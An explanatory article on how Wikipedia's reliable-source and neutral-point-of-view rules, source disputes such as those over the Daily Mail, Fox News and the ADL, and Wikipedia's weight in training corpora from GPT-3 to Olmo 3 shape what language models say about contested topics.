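# How Wikipedia's sourcing and neutrality rules shape what language models learn about contested topics

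## How does an encyclopedia article reach a language model's answers?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Anyone can change most articles, but editors hold one another to written rules about what an article may say. Statements should rest on reliable sources, meaning published sources that editors accept as having a reputation for checking facts. Under the neutral point of view policy, an article should describe all significant published views fairly and in proportion, without taking sides. A subject usually gets its own article only if it is notable, meaning that independent reliable sources have covered it substantially.

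A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people now ask them questions they once looked up in an encyclopedia or a search engine. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, said that human traffic had fallen by 8% while bots collecting text for language models were straining its servers (Newsday, 2026). When editors agree on how an article should describe a dispute, their decision can therefore reach people who never open the article.

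### How a language model learns from text

Developers train a language model on a collection of text called a corpus. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about four characters in English. During training, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough training, a model that receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" assigns most of the probability to "Paris." The model learns this fact because it helps with prediction, without anyone entering it into a database. It learns other regularities in the same way, including which adjectives usually appear next to a politician's name.

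Developers rarely use all the data they collect or give every source equal weight. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one case in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its Olmo 3 models as well as the models. The developers collected about 9 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from them. Web pages had a mixture weight, or share of the mix, of 76.1%, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together had 0.04%.

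The pool held 137 billion tokens of computer code and Olmo 3's mix held 409 billion, so the model made about three full passes, or epochs, over the code on average. It saw only about two-thirds of the encyclopedia text. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT and Gemini as "largely trained using data from Wikipedia." That would be badly wrong for Olmo 3's mix, but OpenAI and Google do not publish theirs, and some other corpora give Wikipedia far more weight.

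This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. For leading models it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text from a smaller, more selective corpus. The term has no standard definition, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats it as a separate phase between pretraining and what comes after. Olmo 3's developers chose 100 billion tokens for mid-training to improve the model's code, mathematics and general knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues argue that a valuable but small source may make little difference among trillions of tokens, so developers may do better to save it for mid-training.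 This reasoning is relevant to any source of Wikipedia's size.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a news story or a recipe but has no consistent way of responding to a user. Developers supply that in post-training, where they train the model on example answers and then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining mix. Post-training can still change how a model handles politics, for instance by teaching it to decline a question or to lay out several positions, so an answer on a disputed subject reflects both the text the model read and the outputs its developers rewarded.

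### What makes a topic contested

A contested topic is one on which sizeable groups of people, and usually published sources too, hold incompatible positions. They may disagree about facts, values or wording. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 political questions, which include all three kinds of disagreement.

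Whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring is a hard question of fact. Five of the models answered yes and four answered no, and evidence could in principle show that one group was mistaken. Whether children should have the right to make the main decisions about their own lives is a question of value. Two models said yes and seven said no, but there is no correct answer, so a critic who calls either response slanted has to specify the standard of comparison. Whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct name for the water between Iran and Arabia is a question of wording, and people can disagree about it even if they agree on every fact. An encyclopedia can attribute rival opinions to the people who hold them, but it still has to use some name for the water.

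Most real controversies mix these elements, but the distinction matters because a model can report the facts of a dispute accurately while using one side's vocabulary. A test of factual accuracy would not detect that.

### Why one answer does not establish a belief

A single reply is not enough to show that a model has learned something about a contested topic. Here, a model belief means a claim that a model asserts consistently across wordings and contexts, with no assumption about inner experience. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models answer honestly, uses a similar criterion while acknowledging that the word "belief" is debated. There is some evidence that the word is useful. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and found that, for highly capable models, it helped an observer predict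 the model's responses to new prompts.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows why repeated questioning is necessary. The researchers asked ten models to agree or disagree with paired statements that used different political vocabulary. One statement called for British military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion." The other called for the same assistance to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation." Across all the topics and both answer formats, swapping such loaded terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for models whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed commercial models. In those cases, a researcher who tried only one version would have recorded a position that the other version contradicts. The reversals may not be random, because "regime"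 and "unprovoked" carry assumptions that a model may be responding to.

A model's answers depend on the kind of task as well as the wording of the prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on invented documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text containing it. Reading other material at length can also change a model's answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. Some stances are more stable than others. Alali and colleagues varied the arguments, phrasing and language of their prompts, and found that stances held under every method in 118 of 216 combinations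 of model and issue.

Consistency also does not guarantee truth. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, placed harmless, irrelevant sentences before test questions and found that answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. This tendency holds across many questions, most of which have undisputed answers. If a corpus repeats an error or a one-sided phrase often enough, a model may repeat it very consistently.

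### Three routes from Wikipedia to an answer

Most directly, the articles themselves serve as training text. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes complete snapshots of Wikipedia, known as dumps, which anyone can download. The articles in them are in wikitext, a markup language that mixes prose with codes for links, tables and footnotes. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) explains that researchers remove pages without content, such as redirects, and strip out the codes to leave something closer to natural language. They mostly use the result for pretraining, but they have also built question-and-answer sets from Wikipedia articles for post-training and benchmarks for evaluating finished models.

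Wikipedia can also influence which other text a model is trained on. Developers often score web pages with a small model called a quality classifier, then drop low-scoring pages or include them less often. They need examples of good writing to build the classifier, and some have used Wikipedia articles or pages that Wikipedia cites. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), the positive examples for Google's filter for PaLM, a 2022 model, included Wikipedia samples and books, and the negative examples were ordinary web pages. A page can score well on a filter like this because it resembles encyclopedia prose, so Wikipedia's rules on tone and sourcing also affect the corpus through pages that no Wikipedia editor has touched. Not all developers use Wikipedia this way, and Olmo 3's developers built their web filter from questions, answers and chat transcripts instead.

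The remaining route is retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up pages when it answers instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Wikipedia was the most cited domain in every search system it compared, appearing in 49% of queries to an OpenAI search model and 28% of queries that Google answered with an AI Overview. Retrieval can provide the current version of an article, usually with a link, while text from training has no link and dates from the day of the snapshot.

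The following sections mostly concern training text and filters. Both shape the model itself, so they can affect every answer, including those the chatbot gives without looking anything up, and users are unlikely to notice their influence.

### Following one claim from newspaper to answer

The claim that a short conversation with a chatbot uses half a liter of water resembles an estimate that Li and colleagues published in 2025. They estimated that 10 to 50 medium-length responses from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could consume about 500 milliliters, or 10 to 50 milliliters per response, depending on when and where the model ran. Google, using a different accounting method, estimated about 0.26 milliliters for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. The disagreement is partly factual and partly about what "uses" should cover, such as whether to count water that power stations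 consume. Whether the amount is acceptable is a question of value.

A newspaper reporter who has only one sentence for the larger estimate may leave out the range, the model's name and the condition about time and place. The sentence would then present a qualified estimate for an old model as a fact about chatbots in general.

A Wikipedia editor who wants to use the story has to decide whether the newspaper is a reliable source for this claim, whether to write "researchers estimated" or state the figure flatly, and whether to include Google's number beside it. Wikipedia's rules apply to each of these choices. Once the sentence is in the article, it can remain there after its source becomes unavailable. *MegaWika 2* (2025), which presents a dataset pairing Wikipedia articles with the web pages they cite, reports that a substantial fraction of the cited pages returned "page not found" notices,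 refusals, advertising or other unusable text. Some of those pages may still open for a human reader, since many sites block automated downloads, but a developer who wanted to train a model on the sources along with the article would not get usable text from them.

More information is lost when articles enter a training corpus, which usually keeps the wording that editors settled on but not their sources or objections. Stripping the markup generally removes the footnotes that cite those sources. The discussion pages where editors argue over phrasing are usually absent too, since Johnson and colleagues list only one-off datasets of them. The text can also be out of date. The Olmo 3 developers used Wikipedia text from March 2023 for models they released in late 2025, so the Wikipedia portion of their training data lacked any corrections that editors made in between.

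The web portion of the same corpus may also contain the original newspaper story, blog posts that repeat it and copies of the Wikipedia article on other sites. Developers try to delete near-identical copies, but paraphrases remain, so it is difficult to tell from an answer alone whether a model learned a claim from Wikipedia, the newspaper or both.

Training then combines all of this in the model's parameters. Earlier research cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that when texts conflict, models tend to adopt the claim that appears more often or comes from sources that seem trustworthy. A memorable half-liter figure on thousands of pages could therefore influence the model more than a careful comparison in one encyclopedia article. Post-training may lead the model to add a caution that estimates vary, or to omit one to keep the answer short.

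The last changes to an article's information happen when a user asks a question. A user who asks why AI wastes so much water is assuming that it does, and the model may accept that assumption. If the chatbot searches the web, it may find a newer version of the article and give a different figure from the one it would have given without searching. A link beside that figure is only weak evidence that the figure is correct. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites growing evidence that citations in AI-generated text routinely fail to support the claims next to them. In its own tests, GPT-5 cited a web page in 97.8% of responses and was accurate in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages less often than any other model and was accurate in 93.7%.

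## How do Wikipedia's rules decide what an article on a disputed subject may say?

When Wikipedia's volunteer editors disagree, they argue from written rules, most of which concern sources. No board of experts rules on which side of a dispute is right. The core content policies are verifiability, no original research and neutral point of view. Guidelines on reliable sources, notability and fringe theories add detail, and policies take priority when the two conflict.

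The policies have been fairly stable in recent years, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide for outside researchers written mainly by Wikimedia Foundation staff. The Foundation rarely acts directly on articles, but in March 2025 it set up a working group to standardize neutrality policies across Wikipedia's language editions. *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (UTS, 2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, treats this as a break with the Foundation's earlier restraint. The group's draft standard came up for discussion in June 2026. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia's policy already contained everything in the draft, so its editors had nothing to change. Other editions write and enforce their own rules, and in 2025 only 126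 of more than 300 had a formal neutrality policy.

### What a claim needs before it can enter an article

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, an editor may add a statement only if a reliable source has already published it, even if the editor is certain it is true. An earlier version of the policy expressed this as "verifiability, not truth." Whoever adds or restores a statement has to show that a source directly supports it, and other editors may remove disputed material that has no citation. They should immediately remove contentious material about living people if it is poorly sourced.

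Editors can keep even a well-sourced fact out of an article if they agree that it does not improve the article. Anyone who wants to include it has to persuade the others.

The policy also requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims, such as surprising claims that mainstream outlets have not covered or claims that contradict the prevailing view among specialists. An unpopular position therefore needs stronger sourcing than a conventional one before editors consider how much space to give it.

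Wikipedia's no original research policy does not allow editors to fill gaps in the sources with their own reasoning. If one source states A and another states B, an editor may not write "A and B, therefore C" unless a reliable source has published that argument about the subject. The policy gives an example of two sentences about the United Nations that use the same facts. Writing that the UN exists to maintain peace, but that there have been 160 wars since its creation, implies that it has failed. Writing that there have been only 160 wars implies that it has succeeded.

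The policy allows routine arithmetic but warns editors not to compare statistics that rest on different methods. This affects the claim that a short chatbot conversation uses half a liter of water. Google's figure is far below the one from Li and colleagues, but the two were calculated differently, so an editor shouldn't write that the researchers exaggerated until a reliable source makes the comparison.

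### Which sources count as reliable?

Wikipedia's rules generally rank peer-reviewed journals, university-level textbooks and books from academic presses highest among publications with a reputation for checking facts, with respected magazines and newspapers next. A source's reliability also depends on the claim. A newspaper may be a good source for an election result but a poor one for the effects of a drug, and English Wikipedia applies stricter standards to biomedical statements.

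A reliable source does not have to be neutral. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government publication that presents only the official view, which is biased but probably an accurate source for the government's position. Editors are supposed to handle bias by attributing opinions and including other views, and to exclude a source only if it gets facts wrong.

The rules restrict self-published material, such as blogs, social media posts and company websites, because nobody independent has checked it. Preprints, which are research papers posted online before peer review, generally fall under the same restriction. Editors may still cite self-published material by an established expert whose work in the same field has appeared in reliable, independent publications, though not for statements about other living people. They may also cite a company's own material for a claim about itself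 if the claim is not "unduly self-serving." Google's estimate of its own water use could fail that condition, so an editor would do better to cite an independent publication that had examined it.

Primary sources are close to the event they describe, and include eyewitness accounts, breaking news stories and scientific papers that report the authors' own experiments. An editor may use them for plain description, but any interpretation has to come from a secondary source, such as a review article or a work of history. An editor can therefore cite the paper by Li and colleagues for what they estimated, but a judgment that chatbots waste water would need another source. Because that judgment is an opinion, the article would also have to name whoever holds it.

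Wikipedia does not qualify as a reliable source for its own articles, because anyone can edit it. Editors also have to watch for newspapers that took a fact from Wikipedia, since citing them for that fact would be citing Wikipedia indirectly.

### When does a subject get its own article?

A statement that passes all of these tests may still have no article to go in if its subject is not notable. Wikipedia's notability guideline generally calls for more than one source and distinguishes detailed coverage from passing mentions. A book-length history of IBM is detailed coverage of the company, while a newspaper's remark that Bill Clinton played in a high-school jazz band called Three Blind Mice is only a passing mention of the band. Press releases and autobiographies do not count toward notability, and brief news coverage may not be enough.

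The notability guideline calls Wikipedia "a lagging indicator" because a subject qualifies only after the outside world has noticed it. Notability does not control an article's contents, so an organization without its own page may still appear in an article about a wider subject.

### How much space does each view receive?

Once editors have sources, the neutral point of view policy governs how they use them. Johnson and colleagues divide the policy into tone and due weight, and consider due weight harder to assess.

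Under Wikipedia's rules on tone, editors should attribute opinions and state undisputed facts plainly. An article should not state as fact that someone is the greatest baseball player, and it should not say that "scientists believe" the Earth is round, which would suggest serious doubt. Editors should also generally use neutral terms, but an article may use a judgmental name, such as the Boston Massacre, if reliable English-language sources mostly use it.

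Due weight means that a view receives space roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its support among Wikipedia's editors or the general public. The principle also covers pictures, links and the order of material. If reputable sources disagree and neither side is clearly more prominent, editors should describe both. If one side has far more support, equal treatment would be a false balance. The policy's example is a sentence that sets the Nazi hunter Simon Wiesenthal against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Naming one activist for each side makes an overwhelming majority view and a tiny minority view look equal.

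In 2003, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed a rule of thumb that editors still use. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters an editor can name. A view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in Wikipedia, "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not," except perhaps in an article about a side issue. The rule therefore excludes the work of a researcher who has correctly overturned a consensus, just as it excludes a crank's, until reliable sources take it seriously. Editors accept this because they cannot tell the two apart without judging the research themselves.

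Editors have a separate guideline for fringe theories, which are ideas that depart significantly from the mainstream view in their field. A fringe theory can have its own article if independent sources have covered it, but the article must explain how experts regard the theory. For example, the article on flat-Earth beliefs can describe them at length, but the article on the Earth does not mention their modern supporters. Editors may not create a second article on the same subject to give a view more favorable treatment than it gets in the first.

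The guideline applies to scholarship and science. The Wikipedia essay *What FRINGE is not*, which is some editors' advice and not policy, argues that a political opinion cannot be fringe in this sense, however few people hold it, and that due weight alone should determine how much space it gets. Many disputes involve both scientific claims and political opinions. An editor might reject a campaigner's medical argument as fringe and still have to decide how prominently to report the campaigner's demand for a change in the law.

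### How do editors settle disputes over sources?

A disagreement usually begins on an article's talk page. If it is about whether a source is reliable, editors can take it to a public forum called the reliable sources noticeboard. Editors who want a more formal decision can open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to take part. An editor then closes the discussion by stating what the participants agreed on.

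Wikipedia calls this agreement consensus, and in principle it depends on the quality of the arguments, not the number of votes. Some editors doubt that this holds in practice. One of them, ToBeFree, wrote in response to Risker's article that consensus-building "often ends up as a vote" and that different Wikipedias naturally reach different results.

Editors summarize the outcomes for frequently disputed sources in a public table, Wikipedia's perennial sources list. A source generally qualifies for the list after two significant discussions or one uninterrupted request for comment. Once a request for comment has produced a decision, normally only a newer one can overturn it. A publication that is missing from the list may be excellent, terrible or simply obscure. The list uses five main categories:

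| Category | What it means for an editor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Usable in most cases within the source's area of expertise | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* |
| No consensus, unclear, or additional considerations apply | Usable in some contexts, after a case-by-case check | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | Not normally usable, and never for information about a living person | *The Daily Wire*, *Daily Kos* |
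| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial statements by the source about itself | *Daily Mail*, *Occupy Democrats* |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to the site, usually because of spam or other persistent abuse | *Natural News*, *ZoomInfo* |

Wikipedia's deprecated sources page distinguishes deprecation from a technical ban. An editor who cites a deprecated source may see a warning, but can dismiss it and save the edit. If the source is blacklisted, the editor can't save the edit unless an administrator has made an exception for that link.

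A rating can apply to only one subject or period. Editors rate the *New York Post* as marginally reliable for entertainment and generally unreliable for most other subjects. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when Red Ventures bought it, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled, AI-generated articles.

Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that after editors rate a source unreliable, the median time a citation to it stays in an article falls to about a third of what it was.

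### Three disputed sources

In February 2017, English Wikipedia's editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source. Supporters pointed to the paper's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication." The *Mail* became the first deprecated source. Editors can still cite it about itself, but its coverage no longer helps establish that a subject is notable.

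Some editors objected to the ban on the *Daily Mail* because the paper was reliable on certain subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The *Mail* strongly contested the decision, and *The Times* argued in an editorial that the editors' motive was "less a concern for accuracy than dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions." Wales defended the ban, saying the paper ran stories that were not true, and editors reaffirmed it in 2018. The objection about subjects and periods has some force, because a blanket rule also excludes the paper's accurate reporting, and editors later used narrower ratings for other outlets.

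Editors can change a source's rating, as they did with the American broadcaster Fox News. In 2010 they concluded that it was politically biased but generally reliable, a judgment consistent with the distinction between bias and accuracy. In July 2020 they withdrew the "generally reliable" rating for politics and science, citing its downplaying of COVID-19, allegations that it had spread misinformation about climate change, and its false reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities.

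Another request for comment in 2022 ran to roughly 100,000 words (637,011 bytes). According to The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2022), some participants considered Fox's website generally unreliable on politics and science, while others considered it marginally reliable. The closing statement at Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard recorded agreement only that its reliability was unclear and that additional considerations applied. Editors could no longer use it to support exceptional claims about those subjects. By June 2024 they had lowered its rating on them to generally unreliable, and this included its talk shows. The rating does not cover Fox's other reporting or its local affiliates.

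During these debates, some editors replied that any large news organization publishes errors and retractions. That is true, so a list of one outlet's mistakes proves little unless someone compares it with the records of outlets that kept a better rating. In 2025 the Media Research Center, an American conservative group, made a broader complaint, describing the perennial sources list as a blacklist biased against conservative outlets.

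The third dispute concerned the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an advocacy organization that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes widely quoted figures on antisemitic incidents. In early 2024 it was on the list as generally reliable, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. A discussion that began that April drew 120 editors over two months, and in June they downgraded the ADL to generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism.

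The administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group, published misinformation without retracting it, and habitually conflated criticism of Israel's government with antisemitism. Editors also cited its decision to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They still rated the ADL generally reliable on topics outside the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including American hate groups and extremism.

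The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organizations criticized the downgrade. Stephen Harrison, who covers Wikipedia for *Slate*, countered that headlines had wrongly suggested a complete ban, but added that editors could better explain why they treat advocacy groups differently in different contexts. The decision matters despite its narrow scope because the conflict is one of the subjects on which people most often quote the ADL. Articles on the conflict can still include the ADL's views if reliable newspapers report them. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, said journalists could start to ignore the ADL's data too, which would leave editors with fewer such reports to cite.

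### A worked example of filtering

An example with invented numbers shows how these rules combine. Suppose a country is debating whether to lower the voting age to 16. In a survey of 1,000 people, 495 want to lower it, 495 want to keep it at 18, and 10 want to abolish the age limit. Of the 400 articles in reliable sources that argue for a position, 297 are for lowering the age, 99 for keeping it and 4 for abolishing the limit.

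Editors following due weight would rely on the 400 articles and ignore the survey. They would probably leave out abolition as the view of a tiny minority, since 1% of the articles support it. The other 396 articles split 75 to 25, so a 1,200-word passage would give 900 words to supporters of a lower age and 300 to opponents, although the public is evenly divided between them.

Now suppose editors deprecate one newspaper, the *Courier*. It published 36 of the articles, 27 for keeping the age at 18 and 9 for lowering it. Without it, 288 articles favor lowering the age and 72 favor keeping it, a split of 80 to 20. The opponents' space falls from 300 words to 240.

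| | Lower to 16 | Keep at 18 | Abolish the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Articles in reliable sources | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% |
| Space on Wikipedia | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Space after the *Courier* is deprecated | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose there are *N* articles on the two remaining sides, and the deprecated outlet published *n* of them. If a view has a share *b* of all *N* articles and a share *x* of the outlet's articles, removing the outlet changes the view's share by *n*(*b* − *x*) / (*N* − *n*). Here that is 36 × (0.25 − 0.75) / 360, a loss of five percentage points. If the *Courier* had divided its articles 75 to 25 like the rest of the press, removing it would not have changed the view's share.

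The formula does not include the reason for the deprecation. The passage on the voting age would shift just as far if editors had deprecated the *Courier* for inventing quotations in its sports pages. A decision about accuracy can therefore change an article's political balance even if no editor intended it.

The example shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size, because real editing is less mechanical. Editors do not count articles, and they give a scholarly book more weight than a column. Most news reports describe several positions without endorsing any, and other newspapers may well print the same arguments as the *Courier*. The policy also sets no percentage below which a view must be left out, so the abolitionists might get a sentence if a former prime minister joined them.

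### How the rules became firmer against fringe claims

Early editors worked under a more permissive neutrality policy. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who is now a critic of the site, drafted a version in January 2002 under which no article should "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct." Under the present policy, editors should instead cover views proportionately, and they are explicitly not required to present every minority view or extraordinary claim as equally valid.

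The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (*American Political Science Review*, 2023) that the change came largely from within Wikipedia. Steinsson analyzed how the content of articles had developed and traced the disputes among their editors. The early rules were ambiguous enough that an editor could read "neutral" as giving each side a hearing or as following the best sources, so people on both sides of a dispute could cite the same policy.

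In Steinsson's account, editors who opposed pseudoscience and conspiracy theories won a series of early disputes over what the rules meant, and those victories became precedents for later arguments. Many editors on the losing side grew discouraged and left, or other editors forced them out, which made later disputes easier for the winning side. Over the years, articles became more willing to call a claim false or pseudoscientific in Wikipedia's own voice. The perennial sources list strengthened the trend because editors could point to it when they objected to a weak citation.

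Steinsson notes that Croatian Wikipedia lent credence to pseudohistory and anti-LGBT rhetoric even though it shared English Wikipedia's core rules. This supports the idea that editors matter as well as rules. However, the two editions also draw on different national presses and have communities of very different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the editors.

Steinsson defines the "pro-fringe camp" as editors more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism. He also observes that Wikipedia has "taken sides on contested subjects" and that people perceive a liberal bent in its coverage of American politics. Including conservatism in the definition complicates the study's good news, because it is hard to separate the departure of editors who believed false things from the departure of those who held right-of-center opinions. The same process could have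 made articles more accurate about vaccines but less varied in their views of taxation.

### Do the rules filter out errors or opinions?

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, usually under a pseudonym, so readers cannot rely on an author's credentials. The citation requirement lets them check claims against sources and gives editors a reason to delete invented ones. The due weight rule prevents a small, energetic group from presenting its theory as half of a scientific debate. The obvious alternatives, weighting views by opinion polls or by editors' preferences, would do this less well. Using polls would give popular errors a large share of an article, and using editors' preferences would favor those with the most free time.

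Defenders can also point out that editors debate sources in public and archive their discussions, so an outsider can see why a source lost its rating. The list includes unfavorable ratings of left-wing outlets such as *Daily Kos*, *Occupy Democrats* and *The Grayzone*, so conservative outlets are not the only ones affected. However, this does not show that editors apply the same standard to both sides.

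The best argument against the rules is that even an impartial editor who follows all of them can produce a slanted article. If journalists and academics as a group lean to one side of the public, an article that represents their work proportionately will lean the same way. How far the cited sources lean is an empirical question, but the policy does not correct for any lean.

The way sources qualify is also partly circular. Under the verifiability policy, one mark of a questionable publication is that other sources widely consider its views extremist or promotional. Outlets with good reputations therefore help decide which others count as reliable. This works well when they judge a newcomer's accuracy correctly, but if they share a mistaken belief, they can exclude the publication most likely to expose it.

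The seriousness of these objections depends on the kind of disagreement. On a question of fact, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, researchers usually know more than the public, which is a good reason to follow them when the two disagree. On a question of value, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, experts can clarify the consequences but cannot settle what people ought to want. The case for weighting views by their prominence in newspapers and journals, rather than by their support among the public, is therefore much weaker. Wikipedia's due weight rule allots space according to the sources in both cases, although editors must attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

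## How much weight do training corpora give to Wikipedia and to the pages it cites?

English Wikipedia made up about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens in GPT-3's corpus, or 0.6%. Sampling text in proportion to size would give it the same share of the training data. Several developers have given it far more, and some have also used it to decide which web pages to train on.

### How often did earlier models read Wikipedia?

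Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list the size and mixture weight of each source in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, so the number of passes over a source follows from a short formula:

passes = mixture weight × training tokens ÷ source size

Most of the web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its 410 billion tokens had a weight of 60% in the 300 billion tokens used for training, which gives 0.6 × 300 ÷ 410 = 0.44 passes, so training left out more than half of that text. Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens had a weight of 3%, which gives 0.03 × 300 ÷ 3 = 3 passes. The paper reports 3.4, probably because the published weight and size are rounded. GPT-3 therefore trained on each Wikipedia token about 7.7 times as often as on each Common Crawl token (3.4 ÷ 0.44).

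That ratio understates Wikipedia's advantage over the web as a whole, because OpenAI had already filtered Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues accepted a small risk that the model would memorize repeated text instead of learning general patterns (overfitting) in exchange for better training text.

Other developers of the period made similar choices. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google gave Wikipedia a weight of 6% in the model's training data. Google set the weights partly to avoid repeating small sources like Wikipedia too often, but the paper's figures still imply that the model trained on each Wikipedia token 6.8 times as often as on each token of filtered web text. The Pile, a public corpus from 2020, included three copies of English Wikipedia. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used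 Wikipedia in 20 languages and made 2.45 passes over it, compared with 1.10 over its main web corpus.

Olmo 3's developers gave Wikipedia no such advantage. Their model made two-thirds of a pass over the encyclopedia's text, which is close to the average for their whole data pool.

| Model | Wikipedia's share of the mix | Passes over Wikipedia | Compared with other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 | 7.7 times the rate for Common Crawl |
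| GLaM (2022) | 6% | Not stated | 6.8 times the rate for filtered web pages |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.45 | 2.2 times the rate for Common Crawl |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 0.04% | About 0.67 | About the average for the whole pool |

The absolute amount of Wikipedia text also fell. GPT-3 was trained on about 10 billion tokens of Wikipedia, counting repeats. Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 20 times as many tokens overall, but only about 2.4 billion of them came from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

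### What do recent developers publish?

Some recent open projects differ from Olmo 3. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. The corpus can include Wikipedia, whose license allows reuse, but has to leave out most newspapers and recent books. The researchers downloaded the English-language Wikimedia sites in March 2025 and kept the talk pages, which most corpora lack. A model trained on the Common Pile can therefore learn from the objections to an article as well as from the article.

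To test the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on a trillion tokens. They assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality and repeated them six times, the most they aimed to repeat any source. They trained a second model on roughly the same mix twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 12 trillion tokens. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) lists Wikipedia among the corpus's high-quality sources, along with court opinions, patents and online forums. The corpus also includes a source called "Wikipedia-Extended." The team first removed duplicates from the whole corpus so that any later repetition would be deliberate.

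A training corpus can contain more of Wikipedia's content than Wikipedia's line in the data table indicates. For K2-V2, the team had another language model write question-and-answer pairs based on documents in the corpus, producing about 950 billion words. If those documents included Wikipedia articles, K2-V2 trained on some of the articles' claims again in reworded form, which Wikipedia's mixture weight doesn't count.

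Some developers publish too little to calculate how much weight Wikipedia gets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes the training data for Beam, the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. It divides 23.8 trillion training tokens into English web text, multilingual web text, code, science and mathematics, and "other." It gives no separate figure for Wikipedia, which could be in several of these categories.

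OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish even less about their leading models. According to the K2 Team, the data compositions of frontier models have increasingly become "black boxes." Claims about how much Wikipedia text ChatGPT or Claude was trained on are therefore guesses, and the older GPT-3 figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Why can a small share still mean many repeats?

A mixture weight is easy to misread because it depends on the length of the whole training run. Suppose a developer has 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and trains a model on them six times, for 18 billion tokens in total. Those tokens would make up 6% of a 300-billion-token run, like GPT-3's, but only 0.08% of a 23.8-trillion-token run, like Beam's. Both models would have been trained on every article six times, even though the second figure looks negligible.

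The reverse error is also possible. Olmo 3's 0.04% is half of that 0.08%, but it amounts to less than one full pass over the source. A reader needs the size of the source and the length of the training run to tell the two situations apart.

Mid-training can raise Wikipedia's weight again. In OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's previous generation of models, Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up about 0.1% of the pretraining text but about 7% of a 50-billion-token mid-training mix. The pretraining figure alone therefore greatly understates the emphasis the developers placed on encyclopedia text.

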